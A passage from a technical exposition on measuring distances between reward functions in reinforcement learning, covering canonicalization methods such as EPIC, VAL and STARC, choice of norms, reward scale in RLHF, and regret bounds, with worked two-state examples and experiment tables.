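and the canonicalization returns R_X. The split is linear, and R_X differs from R only by a member of Y. Moving R around within its class changes only R_Y, so the whole class shares one R_X, and two rewards with the same R_X differ only by a member of Y. By Pythagoras, as with shaping alone, R_X is strictly shorter than every other member of the class.

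Uniqueness can fail for other norms, such as Skalse and Abate's example of the L_∞ norm, which measures a reward by its largest entry in absolute value. In the two-state world, the reward for reaching y by staying in x can take any value up to that maximum without affecting the norm or any policy's score, so many rewards have the same smallest norm.

The minimal form need not be level. For a given state and action, let p(s') be the probability of landing in s', and suppose the expected reward has to equal r. With unweighted Euclidean length, the shortest way to achieve this is to set each entry to r·p(s')/Σp², which gives a squared length of r²/Σp². Likelier next states get larger entries, and impossible ones get zero. It remains to choose the potential Φ that minimizes the sum of these squared lengths. For R, the solution is Φ(x) = 5/9 and Φ(y) = 1/9, with the following result:

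| Transition | VAL, random policy | Minimal form |
|---|---|---|
| x, stay → x | −0.208 | −0.278 |
| x, stay → y (impossible) | −0.208 | 0 |
| x, switch → x or y | 0.208 | 0.111 |
| y, stay → y | −0.042 | −0.056 |
| y, stay → x (impossible) | −0.042 | 0 |
| y, switch → x or y | 0.042 | 0.056 |

The squared length over all eight entries is 0.11 for the minimal form, 0.18 for the VAL form and 2 for R. In the minimal form, the two entries for each switch are equal only because the switch works half the time. If it worked nine times out of ten, the reward for success would be nine times the reward for failure.

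Skalse and Abate also describe a canonicalization that projects rewards onto the directions in which the occupancy measures of different policies can vary. With unweighted Euclidean length, this gives the minimal form again, because a reward belongs to Y exactly when it gives all policies the same score. The last column therefore describes the change in behaviour that raises R's score fastest, which is fewer stays in x and more attempts to leave.

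The minimal form is convenient in proofs. Skalse and Abate use it in their standard distance, as does *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they considered it "prohibitively expensive to compute". This seems too pessimistic for Euclidean length in a small environment. The formula r²/Σp² handles redistribution, which leaves a least-squares problem with one unknown per state, or 32 unknowns in their random environments. Other norms can require an iterative search for each reward. The larger obstacle is that computing the minimal form requires the transition probabilities, and in a large or continuous environment one usually has only samples.

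### Estimating the levelled form from samples

VAL can be estimated from samples alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest fixing a policy π and training a neural network to predict V^π, using Bellman updates on data from π. To estimate the levelled reward for a state and action, one samples next states from the environment, averages the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state, and subtracts the predicted value of the current state. Further random transitions give estimates of each levelled reward's length and the distance between two levelled rewards.

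If the network's prediction for each state s is off by δ(s), the output is off by E[γδ(S')] − δ(s), the levelled version of a shaping term. So the output still ranks policies as the original reward does, as long as the averages over next states are accurate. However, two equivalent rewards no longer have the same output if their networks have different errors.

Skalse and colleagues tried the method in Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD experiments, with an 11-dimensional state and a discount of 0.99. The true reward penalizes the distance from the arm's tip to the target and the size of the action. They compared this reward with four others: a copy shaped with a random linear potential, a reward with a second, less important target, a random linear reward, and the negated true reward. The environment is deterministic, so a single next state gives the exact average.

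Before measuring distances, they scaled each levelled reward to length 1. The distance between two rewards is then 0 if they are equivalent, 2 if they are opposite, and √2 (about 1.41) if they are at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them equals 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance.

| Reward compared with the true one | Correct distance | Estimated distance | Cosine from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
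| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Second target | unknown, expected to be small | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The order is as expected, but the distances are far off. A distance that should be 0 was estimated at about 0.9. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This doesn't explain the last row, where the estimate is too small. A better explanation is that independent errors in two levelled rewards make them look less related than they are, which moves every distance towards 1.41.

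The errors probably come from the value networks. With a discount of 0.99, a state's value sums rewards over roughly a hundred steps, but one movement of the arm changes the outcome only a little, so the levelled reward is a small difference between large predictions. For the shaped copy, the network also has to learn the random potential accurately enough to cancel it.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the errors are not a fundamental problem if the goal is only to rank rewards. But the reward with a second target came out much closer to the random reward than to the shaped copy, and the published distances have no error bars. No one could have told from a distance of 0.9 that the shaped copy was equivalent. The paper's appendix also describes a reward that matches the true one on possible transitions and is random elsewhere. This reward would have tested one of VAL's main advantages directly,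 but the results table omits it.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation VAL requires. Direct comparison is supposed to avoid training policies, but finding a value function is also iterative and can take about as much computation as finding an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues answer that VAL only requires sampling from the environment, which anyone who can do reinforcement learning there can already do. Because the policy is fixed, the same recorded transitions can also be reused for every reward being compared, with only the reward labels changed. The method therefore needs one value function per reward but no search for a better policy.

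That answer is weaker for Nyanhongo and colleagues' own applications. With hospital records, for instance, nobody can run a random policy to collect data. π could be the policy that produced the records, but the same state and action seldom recur often enough in a log to average over next states. A second network would have to predict that average, and judging by the results on Reacher, accuracy may then be a bigger problem than computing time.

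### When the environment changes

Levelling removes the reward's dependence on where an action leads. This does no harm in the environment that supplied the transition probabilities, but in other environments it can reverse which action the reward favours. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in the two-state world, so that "stay" moves the agent half the time and "switch" leaves it in place. R still gives 1 for moving from x to y, so the agent should now choose "stay", but the levelled reward still gives 5/24 for choosing "switch" in x.

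The table gives the scores in the changed world for R, for R shaped with the random policy's old values, and for the old levelled reward.

| Action in x | Action in y | R | R after shaping | R after levelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | ½ | ¼ | −¼ |
| stay | switch | ⅓ | 1/12 | −1/12 |
| switch | stay | 0 | −¼ | ¼ |
| switch | switch | 0 | −¼ | ¼ |

Each policy's score under the shaped reward is ¼ below its score under R, so the shaped reward ranks the policies correctly. Its score under the levelled reward is ¼ minus its score under R, so the levelled reward reverses the ranking. An agent that maximizes the levelled reward never leaves x and earns nothing under R.

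*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. For the original and the changed world, the shaped version of R is disentangled, but the levelled version is not. To get a disentangled reward, the paper lets the learned reward depend only on the current state. The only such reward VAL can produce is zero, because the entries of its output must average to zero over the policy's actions in every state.

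Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, because one can canonicalize with the transition probabilities of whichever environment one wants to evaluate. Levelling R again in the changed world gives the right answer, 5/24 for "stay" in x and −5/24 for "switch". This requires keeping the original reward and recomputing the levelled form for each environment.

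It also requires the original reward to be right about individual next states, which a reward inferred from behaviour may not be. Skalse and Abate prove that if a method cannot distinguish redistributed rewards in the training environment, its data are compatible with rewards that lie at the maximum STARC distance from each other in any environment with different dynamics. Their example is a grid where, with equal probability, each move goes straight ahead or slips diagonally to either side. Two rewards can both average 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left, yet be exact opposites once the agent stops slipping.

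Even a tiny change in the dynamics is enough, because redistribution has no size limit. In the two-state world, suppose switching from x earns −999 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails. The average is still ½ if the switch works 50% of the time. If it works 51% of the time, the average falls to about −19.5, while under R it rises to 0.51.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem for both shaped and levelled rewards. Suppose an agent can go from a first state to a third either directly or through a second. Adding γX to the reward for entering the second state and subtracting X from the reward for leaving it is potential shaping, so it doesn't change which route is better at discount γ. At another discount γ', the detour gains (γ − γ')X, and a large enough X of the right sign can make either route better.

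## Removing scale

VAL gives R and its shaped and redistributed copies the same representative, but the representative of 3R is three times as large. Since 3R ranks policies exactly as R does, a second step divides each canonicalized reward by its own length. If c is the canonicalization and n is a norm, the standardized reward is

s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)) if c(R) is not zero, and s(R) = 0 if it is.

Any norm is positive for everything except zero, triples when its input triples, stays the same when its input changes sign, and obeys the triangle inequality. Because c is linear, tripling R triples both c(R) and n(c(R)), so the factor cancels when c(R) is divided by n(c(R)). Multiplying R by a negative number flips the sign of the result, so R and −R map to opposite points, which are at distance 2 if the same norm measures the distance.

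A reward under which all policies are equally good needs its own rule, because its canonical form is zero and the division is impossible. Skalse and colleagues leave such a reward at the origin, which puts it at distance 1 from every standardized reward, halfway between the distances for equivalent and opposite rewards. For NPEC, Gleave and colleagues set the distance to such a reward to 0, reasoning that every policy is optimal under it. The Pearson correlation is undefined when either reward is constant.

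### Shaping first, then scale

The division has to come after the canonicalization. Otherwise a potential that has no effect on the policy ordering can set the scale.

Shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 200, a hundred times the potential used for the shaped copy so far, turns R into (0, 101, −200, −100) and −R into (0, 99, −200, −100). Over all eight entries, the Euclidean lengths of these two rewards are about 347 and 346, compared with 1.41 for R. The middle column shows the distances after dividing each reward by its length and then levelling with the random policy.

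| Pair | Scale first | Shaping first |
|---|---|---|
| R and its heavily shaped copy | 0.30 | 0 |
| Heavily shaped copies of R and −R | 0.0025 | 2 |

In the wrong order, with division before levelling, two rewards with opposite preferences look over a hundred times closer than two equivalent ones. The division shrank both shaped copies by a factor of about 350, and the levelling then removed the potential, leaving both rewards close to zero. Dividing again after the levelling would fix this.

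The same thing can happen in the right order if the canonicalization leaves something irrelevant behind. EPIC does not remove redistribution. Suppose we add 100 to both R and −R when an attempt to leave x fails and subtract 100 when it succeeds. These changes cancel on average and affect no policy's score, but they make up nearly all of both canonical forms. Under uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the two modified rewards is 0.004. Skalse and colleagues use this construction to show that EPIC can assign an arbitrarily small distance to rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

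### Choosing a norm

The usual candidates are L₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries; L₂, the Euclidean length; and L_∞, the largest absolute value. To compare them, take R and the reward for any move, (0, 1, 1, 0), both levelled with the random policy:

| Reward | x, stay | x, switch | y, stay | y, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −5/24 | 5/24 | −1/24 | 1/24 |
| Any move | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ |

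Each entry counts twice, once for each next state. Under L₁, R has length 1 and the other reward has length 2. Dividing each reward by its length makes the entries for switching 5/24 and 1/24 for R, and 3/24 and 3/24 for the other. All eight entries differ by 2/24, so the L₁ distance is 8 × 2/24 ≈ 0.67. Under L₂, the lengths are 0.425 and 0.707. The entries for switching become 0.490 and 0.098 for R, and 0.354 and 0.354 for the other, and the L₂ distance is 0.58.

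The choice of norm can also change which of two rewards is closer to a third. For example, a "settling" reward gives 2 for switching in x and −2 for staying there, but 1 for staying in y and −1 for switching there. It is already in levelled form, because each state's rewards average to zero under the random policy. The last row of the next table uses the range of achievable returns as the norm.

| Norm used for scaling and distance | R to any move | R to settling |
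|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| L₂ | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| L_∞ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Return range | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The reward for any move is closer to R under L₂, the settling reward is closer under L_∞, and the two are equally close under L₁ and the return range. None of these answers is wrong. In the two dimensions that matter here, the standardized rewards form a circle under L₂, a diamond under L₁, a square under L_∞ and an irregular octagon under the return range, and distances along these shapes differ.

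One reason to avoid L_∞ for learned rewards is that a single bad entry can distort it badly. Suppose a levelled reward has 128 state-action pairs whose entries all have size 1, and an error changes one of them to 10. The L₁ length grows by 7%, the L₂ length by 33% and the L_∞ length tenfold. Dividing by the L_∞ length then shrinks every other entry to a tenth of its proper size.

Skalse and colleagues also tried norms that weight each entry by the probability of its transition, so that impossible transitions have no effect. For L₁ and L₂, the weights make no difference to levelled rewards, because all next states of a state and action have the same entry and their probabilities add up to 1. The weighted length is therefore a fixed fraction of the unweighted one. The weights do matter for EPIC's forms, which can have large entries on unlikely transitions. Those entries barely affect the scale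 set by a weighted norm, but they count in full in an unweighted distance. One such combination of weighted norm and unweighted distance reduced EPIC's correlation with regret from 0.78 to 0.05.

### The range of returns

The last norm in the table is max J − min J, the gap between the best and worst scores any policy can achieve. It is ½ for R and 1 for the reward for any move. Dividing a reward by this norm makes the gap 1, so a loss of 0.1 under the standardized reward is a tenth of the range of possible scores.

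Skalse and colleagues prove that this range is a norm on canonicalized rewards. It cannot be negative, and multiplying a reward by k multiplies the range by |k|, because a negative k only swaps the best and worst policies. The range also satisfies the triangle inequality. The best score under the sum of two rewards is at most the sum of their best scores, and the worst score is at least the sum of their worst scores, so the range of the sum is at most the sum of the ranges.

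It remains to show that zero is the only canonicalized reward with a range of zero. If a canonicalized reward has a range of zero, all policies tie under it, as they do under the zero reward. It therefore differs from the zero reward only by shaping and redistribution, so the two have the same canonical form, which is zero. A canonicalized reward is its own canonical form, so this reward is zero.

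That last step fails for rewards in general. The shaping term (0, 1, −2, −1) is nonzero, but every policy scores −1 under it, so its range is zero. The range is therefore not a norm on all rewards. It is not a norm on EPIC's representatives either, because EPIC leaves a pure redistribution unchanged and the range of a pure redistribution is zero.

The drawback is that computing the range requires finding both the best and the worst policy for each reward, and the reason for comparing rewards directly was to avoid that kind of search. Skalse and colleagues did not include this norm in their experiments.

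### When a correlation does the same job

EPIC never divides by a norm explicitly, because the Pearson correlation ignores scale. The two approaches agree under one condition. Let X and Y be two canonicalized rewards evaluated on a random transition, and suppose both have mean zero. Their L₂ lengths, weighted by the probability of each transition, are then their standard deviations. Divide each by its length to get U and V. Then

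E[(U − V)²] = E[U²] + E[V²] − 2E[UV] = 2 − 2ρ.

The Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is half the L₂ distance between the unit-length rewards.

EPIC's canonical rewards have mean zero only when states, actions and next states are drawn independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. The identity therefore holds only if the coverage distribution is the product of these three distributions. Skalse and colleagues note that the EPIC paper leaves this condition somewhat ambiguous. The condition did not hold in the EPIC paper's robot and maze experiments, which sampled transitions from policies.

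The mismatch changes the result in the two-state world. With uniform distributions throughout, both formulas give the earlier distance of 0.23 between R and the reward for any move. If the coverage transitions come from the random policy, which stays put three times out of four, the canonical rewards have means of −⅛ and −¼. Half the L₂ distance is still 0.23, but the Pearson distance is 0.26 because the correlation subtracts those means.

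Skalse and colleagues recommend subtracting each canonical reward's mean under the coverage distribution. Subtracting a mean is only shaping, so the result is still a valid canonicalization, and the identity holds for it. The subtraction also makes the correlation usable with VAL.

### Rewards close to indifference

Standardizing gives every nonzero reward the same length, including one that barely distinguishes between policies. Scaling up such a reward also amplifies any noise in it.

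Suppose a learned reward is 0.02 too high for moving from y to x. If the true reward is R, the standardized estimate is 0.02 from the standardized true reward under L₂. If the true reward is R/100, the same error makes this distance 0.79. A second estimate of R/100 with an error of −0.02 is 1.81 from the first after standardization, close to the maximum of 2, although the raw rewards differ by at most 0.04 in any entry.

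An error of length e in a canonical reward of length ℓ moves the standardized reward by at most 2e/ℓ. To see this, let u be the true canonical reward and v the estimate. Dividing both by ℓ leaves them e/ℓ apart. The length of v differs from ℓ by at most e, so rescaling v/ℓ to length 1 moves it by at most another e/ℓ. The bound holds for every norm, but it is uninformative once e is as large as ℓ. Changing the norm would not remove this sensitivity to error in short rewards, because R/1000 and −R/1000 are almost the same reward but must still be standardized to opposite points.

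The environment can make a canonical reward small even when the raw numbers are not. If the switch worked only once in a thousand attempts, the levelled form of R would be over 400 times shorter, because the agent's choices would have almost no effect on the reward it receives. It is sensible to report the length before division with an estimate of its error, such as the variation between rewards that the same method learns from different samples of data. If either length is no larger than its error, a large distance between two rewards is little evidence that they differ.

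### When scale carries information

Scale is irrelevant only if the agent maximizes the expected return and nothing else. Many training methods add a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a language model is trained to maximize a learned reward r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

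π_ref(response) · exp(r(response)/β).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses. The reward appears only as r/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

A bonus for randomness (entropy) works the same way as a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions. In the two-state world with an entropy weight of 1, the best policy under R switches 60% of the time in x and 52% in y, compared with 98% and 77% under 10R. Anyone who trains on a standardized reward with such a penalty should therefore divide the penalty weight by the same length as the reward. Shaping and redistribution remain harmless because they do not affect the penalty.

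Experiments on the penalty weight also show what changing the reward's scale would do. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the weight and got a range of trade-offs between reward and divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained in several rounds and used a weight of β/i in round i, which has the same optimum as multiplying the reward by i. The decreasing weight clearly improved on a fixed one but did worse than periodically replacing the reference model.

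Scale again stops mattering if a hard limit on the divergence replaces the penalty, because the best policy within the limit is the same for r and 10r. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty is the Lagrangian form of such a limit, so multiplying the reward by ten multiplies the penalty weight that matches a given limit by ten. It also cites two large training efforts from 2025 that used no KL penalty, in which case scale does not affect which policy is best.

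Some training methods change the scale of rewards to keep training stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) squashes the unbounded scores of its reward model into the interval from −1 to 1 to limit the effect of outliers. It calls this "reward shaping", but the step involves neither potentials nor division by a norm. Squashing is nonlinear, so it can change which policy has the higher average reward. With a stronger reward model, training was stable without the squashing and the other stabilizing techniques, and leaving them out worked about as well or slightly better.

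Scale also matters when a designer adds rewards together. Suppose each attempt to switch subtracts 0.3 from the reward R gives. The best policy is then to switch in x and stay in y. If the penalty stays fixed, halving R makes it best never to switch, and tripling R makes it best always to switch. The designer can safely standardize the total, but standardizing R and the penalty before adding them would give the same total whether the penalty was 0.3 or 3, which discards the designer's decision about how much switching matters.

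*AutoRule* (2025) follows the safe order, subtracting a length penalty from each response's reward before normalizing. The penalty is 0 at the target length of 300 and ½ at twice that length. *AutoRule* then subtracts the mean of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation plus 10⁻⁹, so each group gets its own scale. The constant prevents division by zero, but the division still amplifies noise when all the responses in a group score nearly the same.

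*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this kind of normalization as a way to fix an "absolute reward scale". However, the ambiguity it addresses is an unknown constant added to all rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting the mean removes that constant, and only the division affects scale in the sense used here.

Finally, data on people's choices can determine the scale of a reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choices, assumes that a person prefers option A to option B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If people choose A 73% of the time, d must be about 1. Tripling the reward would raise the predicted frequency to 95%, which would not fit the data. The choice frequencies fix the scale of the reward relative to the noise in people's choices. If the noise level is unknown, multiplying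 both the noise and the reward by the same number fits the data equally well, so the scale is again arbitrary.

The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Skalse and Abate describe two common models of imperfect demonstrators. One has a fixed temperature, which controls how often the demonstrator picks worse actions, and the other has a fixed entropy weight. In the two-state world, an observer who knew that the entropy weight was 1 could tell R from 10R by how often the agent switches.

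The scale of a learned reward may depend more on the training settings than on anyone's preferences. If people always chose the better option, a larger scale would always fit the data better, and only some other part of the training could stop the reward from growing. When Gleave and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons, they added a small penalty on the size of the reward model's outputs. They found that the exact weight of this penalty did not matter for performance and mostly controlled the scale of the final reward.

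## What a small distance guarantees about regret

Regret is the return an agent loses under the true reward by following a policy that another reward favours. A distance of 0.58 between two standardized rewards does not show how large that loss would be.

### Two kinds of regret

Optimal-policy regret is the difference in score under the true reward R₁ between a policy that is optimal for R₁ and one that is optimal for R₂. Worst-case regret also covers policies that are not optimal. It is the largest loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) from any switch from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that does not lower the score under R₂, so that J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

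The table gives both kinds of regret in the two-state world as fractions of the range of scores under R. The distances use the levelled form with the random policy. The settling reward, which favours leaving x and staying in y, is the one from the comparison of norms.

| Second reward | Distance from R (L₂) | Distance from R (return range) | Optimal-policy regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
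| 1 for any move | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Settling | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 1 for x→y, −1 for y→x | 0.94 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| −R | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, always switching is best under both rewards, so a fully trained agent loses nothing. But the reward for any move gives the same score to the policy that switches only in x and the policy that switches only in y, while R gives them ⅓ and 0. During training, an agent could drift from the first policy to the second and lose two thirds of the range of scores under R.

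### EPIC's bound

Gleave and colleagues bounded optimal-policy regret. If D is the EPIC distance between R_A and R_B, the regret under R_A of following R_B's optimal policy is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the reward over the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability that either of the two optimal policies makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that an optimal policy makes, no K is large enough, so there is no bound. A uniform distribution over all transitions always gives a bound, with K at most |S|²|A|.

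The 16 in the bound is the product of three factors in the proof: 2, 2 and 4. A policy makes each transition at most K times as often as it occurs under the coverage distribution, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). One policy's scores under two rewards therefore differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the average gap between the rewards. The regret is at most the sum of two such differences, which gives the first factor of 2. For standardized rewards, the average gap is at most 2D, which gives the second. Undoing the standardization multiplies the bound by the length of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂, and this gives the factor of 4.

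With product weights, the last factor can be lowered from 4 to √2, which reduces the 16 to less than 5.7. This is because EPIC's canonical form is at most √(1 + γ²) times as long as the orthogonal projection, which is never longer than the original reward. The proof already needs product weights, because it treats the EPIC distance as half the L₂ distance between standardized rewards.

Even so, the bound is very loose. When R is compared with the reward for any move under uniform distributions, K is 2, ‖R‖₂ is ½ and D is 0.23, so the original formula allows a regret of about 7.4, although the whole range of scores is only ½. The bound excludes nothing unless the EPIC distance is below 1/64. With 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, K can be as large as 4,096, which makes the factor 16K/(1 − γ) exceed 1.3 million. The theorem is better read as a proof that regret approaches zero as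 the distance does.

Gleave and colleagues prove the same limit for continuous spaces, where an optimal policy might make only transitions that the coverage distribution has zero probability of sampling. Two rewards could differ by any amount on those transitions without changing the distance between them. To rule this out, they assume that rewards change at a limited rate between nearby transitions.

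### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard, based on worst-case regret relative to the range of scores. A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂).

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

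J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂).

Completeness also requires d to be zero when all policies tie under both rewards. If r is the worst-case regret as a fraction of the range, the two conditions together mean that r lies between L·d and U·d.

Neither condition is enough alone. A distance that is 0 for every pair of rewards is complete but useless. A distance that is 0 between equivalent rewards and 1 between all others is sound, but it is as large for a tiny difference as for a full reversal.

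All STARC distances are sound and complete. Any two distances d₁ and d₂ with both properties agree up to constant factors, because L₁·d₁ ≤ r ≤ U₂·d₂ implies d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)·d₂, and the same holds with the two exchanged.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The proofs are easiest to picture with occupancy measures, the discounted counts of how often a policy makes each transition. In the two-state world, two numbers are enough. Let u be the expected discounted number of attempts to leave x, and v the number of attempts to leave y. Each policy then corresponds to a point (u,v), and together the policies fill a quadrilateral:

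| Action in x | Action in y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 0 |
| switch | stay | ⅔ | 0 |
| stay | switch | 0 | ⅔ |
| switch | switch | 1 | 1 |

A policy's score is au + bv plus a constant, where (a, b) are the advantages of switching relative to always staying. For R, (a, b) is (½, 0), so the score is ½u. A reward therefore ranks policies by how far they lie in the direction of its arrow (a, b), and policies on a line perpendicular to the arrow tie. If the arrows of two rewards point in different directions, changing the policy along a line of ties for one reward can lower the return under the other.

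Worst-case regret is proportional to the angle between the arrows, as Skalse and colleagues describe it, but only up to constant factors. The reward for any move and the reward that penalizes the return trip both have arrows at 45° to R's in this plane, but their worst-case regrets are 0.67 and 1 because the quadrilateral is longer in one diagonal direction than in the other.

Soundness follows in three steps:

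1. If two standardized rewards are close, every policy has similar scores under both. When no entry differs by more than δ, no score differs by more than δ/(1 − γ).
2. A change of policy that does not lower the score under the second reward can therefore lower it under the first by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).
3. Undoing the standardization multiplies this loss by the length of the first canonical reward. That length is at most a constant times the range of scores, because both are norms on a finite-dimensional space.

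The proof of completeness runs in the opposite direction. If two standardized rewards are a distance d apart, the angle between them is at least a constant times d. Projecting the rewards onto the flat space that contains the occupancy measures can shrink this angle only by a bounded factor, because canonicalization has already removed everything the projection would erase. The region of occupancy measures contains a small ball, so there are two policies, with occupancy measures on opposite sides of the ball, that score equally under the second reward but differ under the first in proportion to the sine of the angle.

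### How large the constants are

These proofs show that U and L exist but give no useful values for them. With the return range as the norm for both scaling and distance, a shorter argument gives the constants exactly. Let J₁ and J₂ now be scores under the standardized rewards, so that each has a range of 1. If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ [J₁(π₁) − J₂(π₁)] − [J₁(π₂) − J₂(π₂)] ≤ d,

because d is the range of J₁ − J₂. So U = 1.

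For the lower bound, shift both scores to run from 0 to 1. Take any policy with scores x under the first reward and y under the second. Mix the occupancy measures of the second reward's best policy and the first reward's worst policy, with weight y on the former. The mixture scores at most y under the first reward and at least y under the second. Moving to it from the original policy therefore doesn't lower the second score, so x − y is at most the worst-case regret r. A mixture of the first reward's best policy and the second's worst shows in the same way that y − x is at most r. The range of J₁ − J₂ is then at most 2r, and so

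d/2 ≤ r ≤ d

in every finite environment. (If all policies tie under the second reward, d and r are both 1.) The table of regrets contains both extremes, since r equals d for the reward for any move and d/2 for −R.

Other STARC distances can have far worse constants. Suppose the switch does nothing, so the agent never leaves its starting state, and it starts in y only once in a thousand runs. One reward gives 1 for pressing the switch in x and 100 for pressing it in y. Another gives −1 and 100. Under VAL with L₂, these rewards are only 0.02 apart, because the entries for y dominate both. But an agent trained on the second never presses the switch in x, and so loses 91% of the range of returns under the first. U must therefore be at least 45 here.

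The reverse error, a large distance with little regret, is just as easy to produce. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing the switch in either state, and another gives 1 in x and −1 in y. The distance is 1.41, as if the rewards were unrelated, but the worst-case regret is 0.2% of the range. The distance is large because VAL with L₂ weights all states equally, however rarely the agent visits them.

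The constants U and L hold for all rewards in one environment, but their values may be quite different in another. This weakens Skalse and colleagues' claim that one should not expect to improve substantially on STARC distances. Two distances can agree up to constant factors and still differ greatly in how well they track regret, and STARC distances did differ in the experiments.

### Is it enough to remove only shaping?

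No distance that removes only shaping and scale is sound. Skalse and colleagues prove this by adding the same large redistribution to a reward and its negation. EPIC placed such copies of R and −R, with a padding of 100, 0.004 apart.

This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, because the bound contains ‖R_A‖₂, which the padding raises to about 50. With K = 4, the bound is about 26, although regret can be at most ½. More padding shrinks the distance and increases ‖R_A‖₂ at the same rate, so the bound stays near 26. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be measured relative to what the agent could have gained, not to the size of the numbers in the reward. For a fixed environment this is the better measure, since padding can make those numbers arbitrarily large.

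The case for EPIC is that it does not assume a fixed environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so testing in the original environment would not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

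The two padded rewards lead to different decisions about leaving x only if the switch works between 49.75% and 50.25% of the time. If it is more reliable than that, leaving x is a bad idea under both rewards, and if it is less reliable, leaving is a good idea under both. EPIC's tiny distance is therefore accurate for nearly every possible switch but misleading for the agent's actual switch, which falls within that narrow range.

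Skalse and colleagues also proved a more general version of EPIC's bound, which covers all pairs of policies with a single constant for all transition probabilities and starting distributions. STARC's guarantee holds only for the transition probabilities used to compute it, but it is much more informative for a reward that will be used only in a known environment. If the reward will be deployed in an unknown environment, only EPIC's bound applies, and it is too loose to certify a particular reward.

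EPIC also lacks a lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can have one in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies may score the same, in which case regret is zero whatever the distance.

Skalse and colleagues give a stronger counterexample, in which two rewards agree in every environment. One reward is 1 when an attempt to leave x fails and 0.01 when it succeeds, the other swaps these values, and both are 0 otherwise. Whatever the probability of success, attempting to leave x has a positive expected reward under both, so the two rewards always rank policies the same way. Under uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.80, larger than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards. So a large EPIC distance doesn't prove that two rewards disagree in any environment.

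### The random-environment experiment

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each action led to about five possible next states on average. The rewards had independent random entries, and some were then made sparse, rescaled, shifted or shaped. Two such rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they compared the first reward in each pair with the rewards at 16 steps along the line to the second. With 16 pairs per environment, this gave 49,152 comparisons.

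For each comparison, they computed optimal-policy regret in both directions, divided each regret by the range of returns, and averaged the two. They then correlated this average with distances built from different canonicalizations and norms, for a total of 223 measures including the regret itself. The table shows some of the correlations. Each column heading gives the norm used for scaling, then the norm used for the distance. "Weighted" norms weight each entry by the probability of its transition.

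| Canonicalization | L₂, L₂ | L₁, L₁ | L₁, weighted L₁ | Weighted L₂, L₂ | Weighted L_∞, L_∞ | No scaling, L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.515 | −0.043 | −0.046 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.224 | 0.052 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| VAL without levelling | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.146 |

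VAL had a higher correlation than EPIC for 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Its main advantage is robustness. Scaling with a weighted L₂ or L_∞ norm and then measuring distance with the unweighted version greatly lowered the correlation for every method in the table except VAL. The same mismatch under L₁ had less effect on EPIC and DARD, whose correlations were 0.749 and 0.621. Skipping the scaling greatly lowered the correlation for all the methods.

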